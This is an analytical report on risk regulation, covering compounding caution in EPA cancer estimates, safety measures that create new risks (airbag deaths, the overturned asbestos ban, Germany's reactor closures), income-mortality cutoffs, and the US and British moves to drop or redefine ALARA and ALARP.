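In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act does not let EPA consider cost when it sets national air quality standards, although states can consider cost when they decide how to meet the standards. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but wrote separately that the Act does not require EPA to eliminate every health risk, however slight, because the agency can judge how serious each risk is.

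### How cautious assumptions multiply

A high estimate of risk can make a poor rule look worthwhile even when an agency weighs costs. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how EPA estimated cancer risks from how much of a chemical reached the environment, how much people took in, and how much cancer each unit caused. At each step, EPA tended to choose assumptions that raised the estimate. It often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and it calculated the greatest individual risk for someone who spent their whole life at the most polluted spot. It used results from the most sensitive animals and counted their benign tumours. It also converted doses from animals to people by surface area instead of weight, which makes the estimate about 13 times higher when the data come from mice.

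The effects of such choices multiply. If a risk estimate is the product of five independent factors, and EPA uses twice the expected value of each, the estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times too high. Suppose a rule costs $64 million a year and would actually prevent 0.2 deaths a year. Its true cost is $320 million per life saved. On the inflated estimate, it prevents 6.4 deaths a year at $10 million each, which is below the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life.

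Viscusi makes a similar point about probabilities but overstates it. If an agency sets each of three independent inputs at a value with only a 5 percent chance of being exceeded, he puts the chance that the true risk is as high as the estimate at 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But that is the chance that all three inputs are that high at once, and the risk could also reach the estimate if one input were extreme and the others only fairly high. If the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve of the same width, the estimate lies 3 × 1.645/√3 ≈ 2.85 standard deviations above the median, and the chance is about 1 in 460. The agency's estimate is still very cautious, and Viscusi cites a study of 141 Superfund sites that found even greater caution.

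EPA generally assumed that cancer risk is proportional to dose, even at low doses. This is the assumption that matters most for tunnel vision. If risk is instead proportional to the square of the dose, cutting exposure to a tenth leaves a hundredth of the original risk, but EPA would calculate that a tenth remained. Its estimate of the residual risk would be ten times too high, even if its estimate of the original risk was correct. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that the proportional model often gives risks hundreds or thousands of times higher than other models at the doses regulators face. Nobody could show which model was right, because the risks at those doses were too small to observe.

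An agency that is more cautious about some hazards than others can also rank them in the wrong order. If chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but the agency overestimates A's risk twofold and B's tenfold, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted agencies to use the expected risk instead. If scientists see a 90 percent chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the cautious estimate of 1 in 10,000.

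EPA was less cautious about lead than about carcinogens. When it tightened the limit on lead in petrol in 1985, it estimated that the change might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart disease and strokes among middle-aged white men. It left out everyone else because the evidence on them was weaker. The estimate would have been much higher if EPA had treated lead as it treated carcinogens.

Defenders of cautious estimates, such as the risk analyst Adam Finkel, argue that these estimates make up for harms analysts leave out, including those from chemicals that are more dangerous in combination. Viscusi objects that nobody has shown the overestimates and the omissions to be of similar size. Agencies would do better to estimate the missing harms directly where possible, and to add any further margin of safety openly when they set the limit.

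### Synthetic and natural chemicals

Viscusi (1995), in *Carcinogen Regulation*, found that the severity of a chemical's cancer risk had little effect on whether the government regulated it. Whether the chemical was synthetic or natural mattered much more. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated 47 percent of the 267 synthetic chemicals in his sample but only 34 percent of the 98 natural ones, although similar shares of the two groups were carcinogenic (50 percent of the synthetic chemicals and 48 percent of the natural ones). Viscusi adds that the synthetic chemicals were less carcinogenic, presumably meaning they were less potent, since a slightly larger share of them caused cancer.

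He attributes the difference to a dislike of unfamiliar risks, which the government shares with the public. But Peter Huber had already pointed out in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers* (1983) that food law itself treats natural substances separately. An FDA official with no bias against synthetic chemicals might therefore have produced much the same figures by following the law. It is also easier to keep an additive out of food than to remove a chemical that the food naturally contains. A table published by the Hoover Institution lists 21 of 30 tested chemicals in roasted coffee as causing cancer in rodents, compared with 79 of 194 commercial pesticides. (Such tests use very high doses, so this does not mean that coffee is dangerous.)

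### What EPA does when it may consider cost

EPA officials took cost into account when the law let them, according to a 1993 article for Resources for the Future by Shreekant Gupta, George Van Houtven and Maureen Cropper, which examined 127 cleanup decisions at 110 Superfund sites. The law required EPA to choose a safe level of remaining risk without regard to cost, but allowed it to consider cost when choosing how to reach that level. The risk levels EPA chose were unrelated to the cost of digging up the soil or the size of the site, but it was more likely to pick a cheaper cleanup method, other things being equal.

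EPA was still willing to pay a lot for permanent cleanup. At a site with 10,000 cubic yards of soil contaminated with PCBs, it would spend an estimated $12 million more to burn the soil than to cover it with clay or asphalt. At a site with ten times as much soil, the estimated difference was $36 million. Here too it was following the law, which directed it to prefer treatment to containment.

These results support Breyer's view that Congress caused much of the problem, and they count against the idea that officials care only about their own hazard. But the law does not explain why EPA accepted higher remaining risks at urban sites than at suburban and rural ones, when it could have aimed for lower risks where more people lived nearby. Gupta and colleagues suggest that city residents may have feared the digging itself. The higher urban risks also fit Hamilton and Viscusi's criticism that EPA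 paid little attention to how many people faced a risk.

### Are strict laws a mistake?

In his critical review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Victor Flatt defended strict rules as a reflection of other values. He added that the public may turn out to be right where the science is uncertain. The cotton dust ruling gives the argument from values some support, since the majority found that Congress had expected the workplace safety law to be expensive and passed it anyway.

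The Delaney clause is harder to defend as a considered choice, because in 1996 Congress changed how the law treated pesticides. That year it also loosened the drinking water law, which later allowed EPA to choose its arsenic limit. Both changes suggest that lawmakers had come to see some absolute rules as a mistake, and that Breyer's vicious circle is easier to break than its name implies.

The benzene case supports Flatt's point about uncertain science. OSHA issued a new final rule in 1987. According to Viscusi's list, it saves 3.8 lives a year, about 11 times the most that the industry witness had expected from the 1978 limit. Viscusi lists the annual risk to exposed workers as 8.8 in 10,000, which is nearly 4 in 100 over a 45-year career. If that is roughly right, the risk was far above the Court's one-in-a-thousand example. The rule was expensive, at $17.1 million per life saved in 1984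 dollars, but the risk was not trivial.

### Hazards that agencies neglect

Some agencies instead do too little about serious hazards. English doctors described byssinosis in the 1820s, but the US government did not limit cotton dust until 1968. By the late 1970s, at least 35,000 current and former cotton workers, or one in 12, had the most disabling form of the disease. Even under the 1978 limit, OSHA expected 13 percent of yarn workers to have at least mild symptoms. Unions wanted a stricter limit, but OSHA rejected it because the industry lacked the technology to meet it.

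The demand for proof can also cause delay. If the 1978 benzene rule would have saved as many lives as its replacement, about 34 people died because of the nine-year gap between the two. In 1985 OSHA applied the Supreme Court's significant-risk test to dust in cottonseed oil mills and decided that the evidence did not justify a lower limit. According to a Justice Department brief, all the medical experts had agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance and recommended medical monitoring of the workers.

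A strict law can protect a rule when the politics change. In 1981, after a new administration took office, the Labor Department asked the U.S. Supreme Court to send OSHA's cotton dust rule back for reconsideration. The Court, which already had the case before it, refused and upheld the dust limits. If the law had let OSHA weigh costs against benefits, the new officials would have had more room to weaken the limits, especially as the cost forecasts were far too high.

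Neglecting a risk can also lead to the excessive strictness that Breyer criticised. Viscusi writes that regulators were lax about asbestos for years, when the risks were large and cheap to reduce. Then a wave of lawsuits by victims pushed OSHA and EPA to issue increasingly strict rules, some of which Breyer thought went too far. Taking the cheap measures earlier might have saved more lives and reduced the public anger that led to the expensive ones.

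## When do safety measures create new dangers?

A safety measure can create new dangers when people switch to a risky alternative, or when the protective work itself injures someone. Tunnel vision can then do net harm. Breyer gave the example of rules for disposing of sewage sludge safely, which he wrote would save one life every five years but also encouraged incineration, which would cause about two cancer deaths a year.

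Over five years, the rules would prevent one death and cause ten. But both figures are forecasts of risks too small to observe, and the result depends on how cautious each forecast is. The rules would cause only as many deaths as they prevented if analysts had overstated the danger from burning ten times as much as they overstated the danger from other disposal, or if towns burned only a tenth of the extra sludge that the forecast assumed. The case clearly illustrates how a rule could backfire, but it is weak evidence that ten people died.

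### Four kinds of tradeoff

In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener call the danger a safety measure is meant to reduce the "target risk" and any danger the measure creates a "countervailing risk". They ask whether the new danger is the same kind of harm as the old one, and whether it falls on the same people.

The table gives one case of each type. Sovacool (2024) describes three of them in *The low‐carbon risk society*, and Broughel and Viscusi mention the airport case.

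| Type | New harm | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same kind | Same people | A ban on a fungicide that may cause cancer lets fungi spread other cancer-causing compounds in food |
| Risk substitution | Different kind | Same people | Tighter airport security leads some travellers to drive, and more of them die in crashes |
| Risk transfer | Same kind | Different people | A factory cuts its toxic emissions but sends hazardous waste to a landfill near other homes |
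| Risk transformation | Different kind | Different people | The closure of a polluting factory protects its neighbours but costs its workers their jobs |

The sludge rules are a risk transfer because they move a cancer risk to the people who breathe the smoke. The same classification applies to medicine, policing and safeguards on AI systems.

Examples of safety measures that create new dangers are easy to find, but it is much harder to say how common they are. Sovacool collected 75 from published work and found between 14 and 25 of each type, but he chose them for their variety. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, warned that banning one hazard can lead people to choose a worse one, but acknowledged that many safety measures, perhaps most, cause no conspicuous shift in risk.

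### When is there a net gain?

A measure saves lives on balance if

T + B − C > 0.

The net number of deaths a safety measure avoids is T + B − C, where T is the number it avoids from the target risk, B is the number it avoids as a co-benefit, and C is the number it causes. To find the cost per life saved, an analyst should divide the measure's cost by this net figure instead of by T alone.

As with cost, looking only at the total can obscure the effect of the last step. The three filters described earlier save 90, nine and 0.9 people a year. If maintaining each one kills one worker a year, together they still save a net 96.9 lives a year. But the third filter causes slightly more deaths than it prevents, so fewer people would die without it.

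C should include only additional deaths. Workers who clean up a waste site face accidents, but many would otherwise be doing other dangerous work, so only the difference in risk between the two jobs counts. Wiener makes this point about a popular argument against Superfund cleanups in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*. He also thinks that risk regulation as a whole has almost certainly helped more than it has hurt.

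Airbags are one of the better-measured cases. According to federal figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19 by the start of 1997, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Both types saved more people than they killed, but passenger-side airbags killed one child for about every five people they saved, and most of those saved were adults.

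By a simple count, this is a gain of 132 lives. Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, starts from such counts but argues that consent, dread and fairness should matter too. All three concerns apply strongly when a device required by law kills a child. Weaker airbags would have killed fewer children but saved fewer adults. Wiener preferred to look for designs that protect both groups better, such as a "smart" airbag.

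### The asbestos ban

In 1989 the EPA issued a phased ban on most products containing asbestos. The Fifth Circuit overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), partly because the EPA had refused to consider the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos.

Most of the dispute about new dangers concerned brakes. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that EPA expected to avoid, and banning them cost relatively little per life saved. The court suggested that it might have upheld this part of the ban if the companies had disputed only those figures. But a study that EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers was inconclusive about whether the substitutes would be safe. The problem was mainly with older cars, which had brakes designed for asbestos. Nearly all new cars already had asbestos-free disc brakes.

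EPA's witnesses also admitted that some substitute fibres might cause cancer. The agency replied that asbestos was a serious and well-understood danger, and that it should not have to wait until scientists had measured the risk of every alternative. The judges answered that "a death is a death". They expected EPA to weigh credible evidence that companies presented, though not to test every substitute.

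EPA expected the brake ban to save about 102 lives over 13 years, or eight a year. Crashes were killing 40,000 to 50,000 Americans a year, so an increase in those deaths of roughly 0.02 percent would have cancelled the benefit. The actual threshold is somewhat higher because EPA had discounted the 102 lives. Nobody could detect such a small change in accident statistics, so neither the companies nor EPA could establish whether the ban would do net harm.

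For some of the other products, the court's objection was closer to Breyer's usual complaint that regulation costs too much for the risk it removes. By EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved, and banning asbestos shingles would cost $72 million to $106 million.

The ruling let companies go on selling products that EPA had tried to remove. According to Rothschild (2024), EPA never again used that law, as it then stood, to ban a chemical already on the market. Congress rewrote the law in 2016, and in 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the one type of asbestos still in use. Requiring more analysis can itself lead to deaths if the target risk continues while the analysts work. Wiener recommends minimizing the combined burden of studying side effects and of missing them. By that standard, the court was right to ask about replacement brakes, for which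 there was specific evidence of danger. EPA might have done better to ban asbestos first in new cars, where safe alternatives already existed.

### Closing nuclear plants

Sunstein uses nuclear power to explain why agencies miss such tradeoffs. Strict safety rules make nuclear plants safer but also more expensive, so utilities burn more coal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates reactors, EPA regulates pollution from coal, and neither has authority over the other's hazard. Wiener finds the same pattern in hospitals, where many injuries from treatment happen because one department doesn't tell another about a patient's allergies or the other drugs the patient is taking.

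Germany closed eight reactors soon after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and its last three in 2023. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. They reached this figure by modelling which power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and how much harm the extra pollution caused.

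If the estimate is roughly right, the closures saved lives on balance only if accidents at those reactors would otherwise have killed more than 1,100 people in an average year. The deaths came from air pollution from the power plants that replaced the reactors. Wind or solar replacements would have added little air pollution, but the same wind and solar power could have replaced coal plants instead.

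### Does the cost of regulation kill?

Some economists argue that every expensive rule creates a countervailing risk, because it leaves people with less money to spend on their health. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky summed up this idea in 1980 as "richer is safer". Companies pass on the cost of a rule through higher prices or lower wages, and families may then put off seeing a doctor or keep an older, less safe car.

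The argument reached the government in 1992, when OSHA proposed setting or tightening limits on hundreds of airborne substances in construction, shipping and farming. OSHA expected the limits to prevent 8 to 13 deaths and 31,000 illnesses a year. According to GAO's *Risk-Risk Analysis* (1992), OMB officials divided the proposal's yearly cost of $163 million by $7.5 million, an estimate of how much spending causes one death. This gave 22 deaths a year, more than the rule was expected to prevent, so OMB suspended its review and told OSHA to examine whether the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented.

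The $7.5 million figure came from Ralph Keeney, a decision scientist who had compared death rates at different incomes. Keeney told GAO that he agreed with the spirit of OMB's argument but that OMB had misapplied his model. GAO objected that the link between income and health was a correlation, and that OMB had ignored the illnesses the rule would prevent. GAO also pointed out that even if construction workers bore their industry's entire cost, each would lose only $29 a year, which was very unlikely to harm anyone's health.

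GAO's point about $29 is weaker than it looks, because a small loss to each of five million people can still cause some deaths, just as a small reduction in risk for each of 100,000 people can save a statistical life. GAO's better point was that death rates hardly fall as income rises above a fairly modest level, so the effect on deaths depends on who pays.

OMB also seems to have forgotten to adjust for inflation. Broughel and Viscusi give Keeney's figure in 1980 dollars, and prices had risen by about 70 percent by 1992. Adjusting for this reduces OMB's estimate from 22 deaths to about 13, the top of OSHA's range for the deaths its rule would prevent.

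### Calculating the cutoff

Keeney's method is vulnerable to the objection that poor health also makes people poor. Viscusi's alternative, which an earlier section used briefly, avoids comparing the death rates of rich and poor. Suppose a rule costs the public X dollars, and people would have spent a share m of each dollar on protecting their own health. They now spend mX less on it. If they spend sensibly, they buy protection up to the point where saving one more statistical life costs V, the value they put on it. Giving up mX of protection therefore costs mX/V lives, and the rule causes one death when

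X = V / m.

Broughel and Viscusi used a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9.4 million. They put health spending at between 10.9 and 17.8 percent of income, depending on whether they used household surveys or national totals, and assumed that it rises by 0.7 percent when income rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the shares by 0.7 implies that between 7.6 and 12.5 cents of each extra dollar goes to health. Dividing the VSL by that share gives a cutoff of between $75.4 million and $123.2 million per life saved, with a midpoint of $99.3 million. On their account, a rule that costs more than the cutoff per life saved should kill more people than it saves.

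At this midpoint, the rule that OMB held up in 1992 looks worthwhile. It would prevent 8 to 13 deaths, while its yearly cost of about $275 million in 2015 dollars would cause around three.

The extra cleanup at Kingston fares much worse. Spending $9.3 million on it would cause about 0.09 deaths, even without adjusting for inflation. This report's earlier estimates were that it would prevent between 0.0009 and 0.012 cancers, so on this reasoning it would have killed at least seven times as many people as it saved. That would be tunnel vision in Breyer's strongest sense. But those estimates leave out some of the cleanup's benefits, and the money would have come from a company whose owners may not have lacked medical care.

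Few rules are that extreme. Broughel and Viscusi looked at nine EPA air pollution rules whose average cost estimates ran from $200,000 to $24 million per life saved, all well below the cutoff. But the range of uncertainty for each rule included saving no lives.

The cutoff is also 8 to 13 times the VSL, because m is between a thirteenth and an eighth. Any rule that fails this test would therefore fail an ordinary cost-benefit test by a wide margin. The calculation matters mainly where the law forbids weighing costs against benefits, as it does for OSHA's limits on toxic substances. GAO thought OMB was using the calculation to bring in a forbidden cost test. Broughel and Viscusi disagree, because the result is measured in deaths rather than money. They are right that an agency has reason to care whether its rule saves workers' lives when the law is meant to protect them. But the estimated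 deaths rise in direct proportion to the rule's cost, so GAO's suspicion was reasonable.

### Does losing income cause deaths?

Richer people live longer on average, but this does not show how much of the difference comes from money. To find out, economists look for people whose income changed for reasons unrelated to their health. The results that Broughel and Viscusi review are mixed:

| What changed people's income or wealth | Researchers | Effect on deaths |
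|---|---|---|
| A Native American casino opened in the county | Evans and Topoleski (2002) | 2 percent fewer deaths after four or more years |
| Swedish lottery prizes | Lindahl (2005) | Lower chance of dying |
| Swedish lottery prizes | Cesarini and colleagues (2016) | No effect on adult deaths |
| Higher American pensions for people born before 1917 | Snyder and Evans (2002) | More deaths in the group with higher incomes |

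People can also spend extra money on dangerous things. Dobkin and Puller (2007) found that drug-related deaths and hospital stays in the United States rose at the start of each month, when benefit payments arrived.

Broughel and Viscusi reply that income matters most in childhood and takes decades to show its effect, so short studies of adults would miss it. This is plausible, and several studies have found that cash payments improve the health of poor children. But it also means that nobody has observed most of the deaths in question.

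Viscusi's method has the same problem, because it assumes that people's last dollar of health spending buys as much safety as the VSL implies. Broughel and Baxter (2021), in *Mortality Risk Analysis for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Occupational Exposure*, acknowledge that some health spending is not very effective. Losing that spending would cause fewer deaths than the method assumes, so the true cutoff would be higher. They also note that people buy safety through better food and safer cars as well as through medicine, which would make the true cutoff lower. Estimates of the cutoff for the United States range from about $8 million to $123 million. Very expensive rules probably cause some deaths, especially if poor families pay for them, but no single cutoff is reliable enough to decide whether a rule should go ahead.

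Broughel and Baxter's own application shows how sensitive the method is to its assumptions. In 2021 OSHA required hospitals and other healthcare employers to protect their staff from COVID-19, at a cost of about $4 billion, and expected this to prevent 776 deaths. Broughel and Baxter calculated that the rule would save a net 735 lives at first, but would cause 2,134 more deaths than it prevented over a century. They assumed that the money would otherwise have grown by 5.6 percent a year, while the cutoff rose by only 1.25 percent. On those assumptions, any rule with a positive net cost eventually causes more deaths than it prevents, however many lives it saves at first. A test that nearly every costly rule must fail seems unlikely to help an agency choose between rules.

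Wiener thinks economists should not treat lost income as a countervailing risk. A measure can create a countervailing risk without costing anything, as when a free vaccine makes some people ill. Deaths from lost income are a rule's cost restated in lives, so an analyst who subtracts both those deaths and the rule's full dollar cost from its benefits may count the same loss twice.

### The benefits nobody was looking for

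Side effects can also save lives. The government limited carbon monoxide from car exhausts to clean the air, and the limits also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, Rascoff and Revesz use this case to argue that analysts look for the harmful side effects of rules and overlook the helpful ones.

Rascoff and Revesz blame institutions as well as methods. In their account, an agency with tunnel vision ignores both the countervailing risks and the co-benefits of a rule. OIRA and the courts then correct only for the countervailing risks, because OIRA has tended to resist regulation and court procedures favour a rule's opponents. The asbestos case fits this account, since companies that wanted to keep selling asbestos raised the danger of non-asbestos brakes. Rascoff and Revesz want agencies to look for co-benefits from the start, and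 Congress to require this in any law that makes agencies study countervailing risks.

They add that there is no convincing reason to expect co-benefits to be rarer than side harms. This is a good reason to look equally hard for both, but it doesn't show that the two are equally large. Wiener now defines side effects to include both, describing them as "potentially ancillary harms or ancillary benefits" in a lecture summary from Peking University Law School.

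Counting a rule's co-benefits as well as its side harms can reverse the verdict on it. Suppose a rule costs $50 million, saves two lives from the risk it targets, causes one death through a side effect, and saves eight lives as a co-benefit. Without the co-benefit, the rule saves a net one life, at a cost of $50 million. With it, the rule saves nine, at about $5.6 million each, well below the $14.2 million the Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life. Climate rules can follow this pattern because burning less coal also reduces fine particles, although EPA no longer puts a dollar value on the deaths this prevents.

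Critics suspect that agencies use co-benefits to justify rules that would otherwise fail, and Broughel and Viscusi list the practice among the reasons official benefit estimates may be too high. A life saved as a side effect is worth as much as any other, so agencies should still count co-benefits, but they should also check whether another measure could achieve them at lower cost. If a separate rule could save the same eight lives for $8 million, the government should adopt that rule first. The original rule would then save only one life on balance, for $50 million.

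## Which tests tell a regulator when to stop?

A regulator can stop when the next measure would cost more than it is worth, when the risk has fallen to a fixed level, or when no better technology is available. In Britain, employers must instead keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators applying different tests can reach opposite conclusions about the same piece of equipment.

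### One filter, four tests

Suppose each of the 10,000 people living near a nuclear plant receives a radiation dose of 0.1 millisieverts (mSv) a year from it. Regulators commonly assume that 1 mSv adds 0.005 percent to a person's chance of dying of cancer, so each year's dose adds a risk of 5 in a million. A filter costing $2 million a year would cut the dose to 0.02 mSv and the added risk to 1 in a million. It would prevent 0.04 deaths a year, at a cost of $50 million per death prevented.

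| Test | What the regulator compares | Must the plant fit the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | The cost with the deaths avoided, at a VSL of $14.2 million | No, because the benefit is only $568,000 |
| Fixed risk level | Each person's yearly risk with one in a million | Yes |
| Best available technology | The plant's equipment with the best that it can afford | Yes, if it can afford the filter |
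| Gross disproportion | The cost with a multiple of the benefit | Only if the multiple is above 3.5 |

The fixed risk level does not depend on cost or on the number of people at risk. If the plant had only 100 neighbours, it would still have to fit the filter, at $5 billion per life saved. If a hazard gave 50 million people a risk just below one in a million, it would kill nearly 50 of them each year, yet the regulator would require nothing, however cheap the remedy.

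A best-technology rule can require a lower dose than the fixed level does. If a $10 million filter could cut the dose to 0.01 mSv, the plant would have to buy it if it could afford to, although the extra $8 million would prevent only one death every 200 years. OSHA's duty to reduce toxic exposures as far as feasible works in much the same way.

### How gross is "grossly disproportionate"?

British employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, traces the gross disproportion test to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Inspectors consider whether the money, time and trouble needed to reduce a risk would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction, and ignore whether the employer can afford it.

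The multiple rises with the existing risk. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a British government taskforce's report (Fingleton 2025), a nuclear company at the highest tolerable level of risk can refuse a measure only if it costs ten times its benefit. At the level regulators call "broadly acceptable", the multiple is one. For doses to the public, the two levels are 1 mSv and 0.02 mSv a year.

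The invented plant lies between them, at 0.1 mSv. If the multiple rises in a straight line with the dose, it is 1.7, and the plant's operator can refuse the filter. If the multiple rises by the same amount each time the dose doubles, it is 4.7, and the operator must fit the filter.

Regulators have reasons to require spending beyond the break-even point. People who live with a high personal risk may deserve extra protection, and the risk estimate may be too low. But this margin can duplicate caution already in the estimate. If an analyst has overstated a risk fivefold to be safe, and the regulator requires spending of up to ten times the estimated benefit, a company may have to spend up to 50 times the actual expected benefit.

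Inspectors rarely do such sums. They mostly ask what more a company could do and why it should not do it, and they usually accept established good practice as enough. Good practice here means practice that satisfies the law, which does not require the best. Fingleton found that companies nevertheless treat published good practice as compulsory, and that each new plant can raise the standard for the next.

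In one case, some ONR inspectors challenged the position of the spent fuel pool in a proven Japanese-American reactor design. They cited a 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, a British plant of a different type. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the company had spent considerable time and money on the dispute. Companies can also win such arguments early. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million by pressing for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility.

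### Turning ALARA into a calculation

Under a similar rule in radiation protection, doses should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. The rule applies to doses below the legal limits, which nobody may exceed whatever the cost of compliance. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body, first recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable" in 1959 and later changed the wording to put more weight on what is reasonable.

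ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk is proportional to dose and no dose is completely safe. Without a threshold, a regulator needs some other reason to stop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) provides one by publishing a dollar value for each unit of collective dose, which is the sum of the doses that everyone receives. American regulators measure this in person-rem, and one rem is 10 mSv. Such a value can be calculated as

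value of one person-rem = VSL × risk of fatal cancer per rem.

Multiplying the Department of Transportation's VSL by a risk of 0.0005 per rem gives $7,100 per person-rem, which is an illustration, not the NRC's official figure. The invented filter would spare 10,000 people 0.08 mSv each, or 80 person-rem in total, which is worth $568,000. The ordinary cost-benefit test gives the same benefit because this is the same calculation expressed in doses.

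The NRC reports that nuclear companies' own spending benchmarks vary widely and generally far exceed its published value. It says the test of reasonableness has gradually given way to an expectation that companies will use any available means to reduce doses. Unclear rules and the threat of enforcement make it safer for companies to overspend than to argue. But a high benchmark is not always wasteful. A company with few specialist welders may pay extra to keep their doses low so they can keep working.

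### The American plan to drop ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA in *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a White House order meant to speed up reactor construction. The Department of Energy has since stopped using ALARA, as McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

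In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its regulations. Companies would instead take specified precautions when doses passed set thresholds. For example, they would still have to train workers in radiation safety above 0.1 rem a year, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The proposal was awaiting a final decision in late August, when NPR published *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

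The NRC found no better model than the linear one behind ALARA, and cited an analysis concluding that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. The yearly limit for workers is 5 rem. In 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon ALARA, explaining that the rule did not require companies to use every possible method. It still reads the rule that way, but now thinks another clarification would not change how people apply it.

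The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the standards for workers and the public were not changing. The proposal would keep the main limits but allow exceptions. Some workers could exceed an annual limit if their doses stayed within a multi-year limit, and companies could apply for higher public limits in particular cases. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that the limits on doses from radioactive discharges would also rise.

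The best argument for keeping ALARA is that the limits alone permit a large risk. On the linear model, receiving 5 rem in a year adds 2.5 in 1,000 to a worker's risk of dying of cancer, more than the 1.8 in 1,000 that arsenic workers faced each year before OSHA's 1978 rule. Forty years at the limit would add a risk of 10 percent. The ICRP's 1990 guidance recommended an average of no more than 2 rem a year, but the NRC kept its limit of 5. Cutting a worker's dose from 4 rem to 3 would be worth about $7,100, but a 5 rem limit would not require a company to do it even if it cost only $1,000. The proposed precautions become stricter as doses rise, but their stated purpose is to prevent doses above the limit, whereas ALARA also requires worthwhile reductions below it.

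The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Will Politics Put More People’s Health at Risk from Radiation Exposure?* adds that an average risk can understate the danger to people who are especially sensitive to radiation. It acknowledges that "reasonably achievable" has no legal definition, but raises the concern that this lets companies interpret the rule in their favour. The NRC worries about the opposite error, that the rule is read too strictly, and both could be right about different companies. A published dollar value that inspectors actually used would help with both problems.

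The NRC says the rule imposes great economic costs, but it expects surprisingly small savings from changing it. It estimates that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year and regulators about $0.9 million. At $7,100 per person-rem, a rise in collective dose of about 1,500 person-rem a year would cancel these savings. The case for the change depends mostly on benefits the NRC expects but could not quantify, including easier development of new reactors. Existing companies may keep their present programmes, in which case they would save little and doses would hardly change.

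### Britain's reforms and the fish at Hinkley Point

Fingleton's taskforce found the same drift in Britain. Regulators lowered their target doses in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had barely changed. The target for the public is now 0.02 mSv a year, less than a hundredth of what the average Briton receives from all sources. On the linear model, a small extra dose adds the same risk whatever people already receive, so this comparison doesn't show that the target is too strict. The taskforce's better evidence is an expensive set of ventilation filters that reduced the dose from releases by only a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. For a member of the public, that lowers the yearly risk by about one in 200 million.

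Fingleton proposed replacing the gross disproportion test with a test of what is "proportionate", and treating broadly acceptable risks as low enough unless there were compelling reasons to go further. At present, a company whose risks are broadly acceptable must still take any reasonably practicable measure to reduce them, though inspectors will not normally pursue it.

The UK government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle, but its detailed response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), was more cautious. It promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in law and to have experts clarify which risks are tolerable, but it keeps the linear model and the legal dose limits. Britain therefore plans to give its rule a clearer stopping point, while the NRC plans to remove ALARA. The campaign group Stop Sizewell C argued in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025)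 that British nuclear regulation was already generally proportionate.

The taskforce's best-known example is fish protection at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant under construction in Somerset that will draw in seawater for cooling. Its developer, EDF, has spent £700 million on these measures: £500 million on specially designed intakes, £150 million on a system for returning fish to the sea, and £50 million on underwater loudspeakers to scare fish away. Fingleton reports EDF's estimate that they would save 528 twaite shad, 18 allis shad, six river lampreys, 0.083 salmon and 0.028 sea trout a year.

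If the plant runs for 60 years, the cost is about £21,000 per fish. Under a later estimate of fewer than 100 twaite shad a year, it would be at least £94,000. By comparison, removing a weir from the River Monnow cost £100,000 and reopened 160 kilometres of habitat to salmon.

But these figures cover only five species. Devon and Severn IFCA (2025), a local fisheries authority, says the plant would kill more than 4.6 million adult fish a year and accuses the taskforce of overlooking this. If the £700 million saved even a tenth of that number each year, the cost would be about £25 per fish. Fingleton also gives no separate count for each system, so nobody can use his figures to calculate whether the loudspeakers, the cheapest of the three, were worth adding to the other two.

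The legal test at Hinkley differs from ALARP. Habitats law requires developers to remove all reasonable scientific doubt about harm to a protected site, and Fingleton reads the case law as requiring them to address any identified risk, however small. He proposed letting developers pay a large sum into a nature fund instead. This could do more for wildlife overall, but it would not replace fish that the local ecosystem needs.

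### When nobody can estimate the probability

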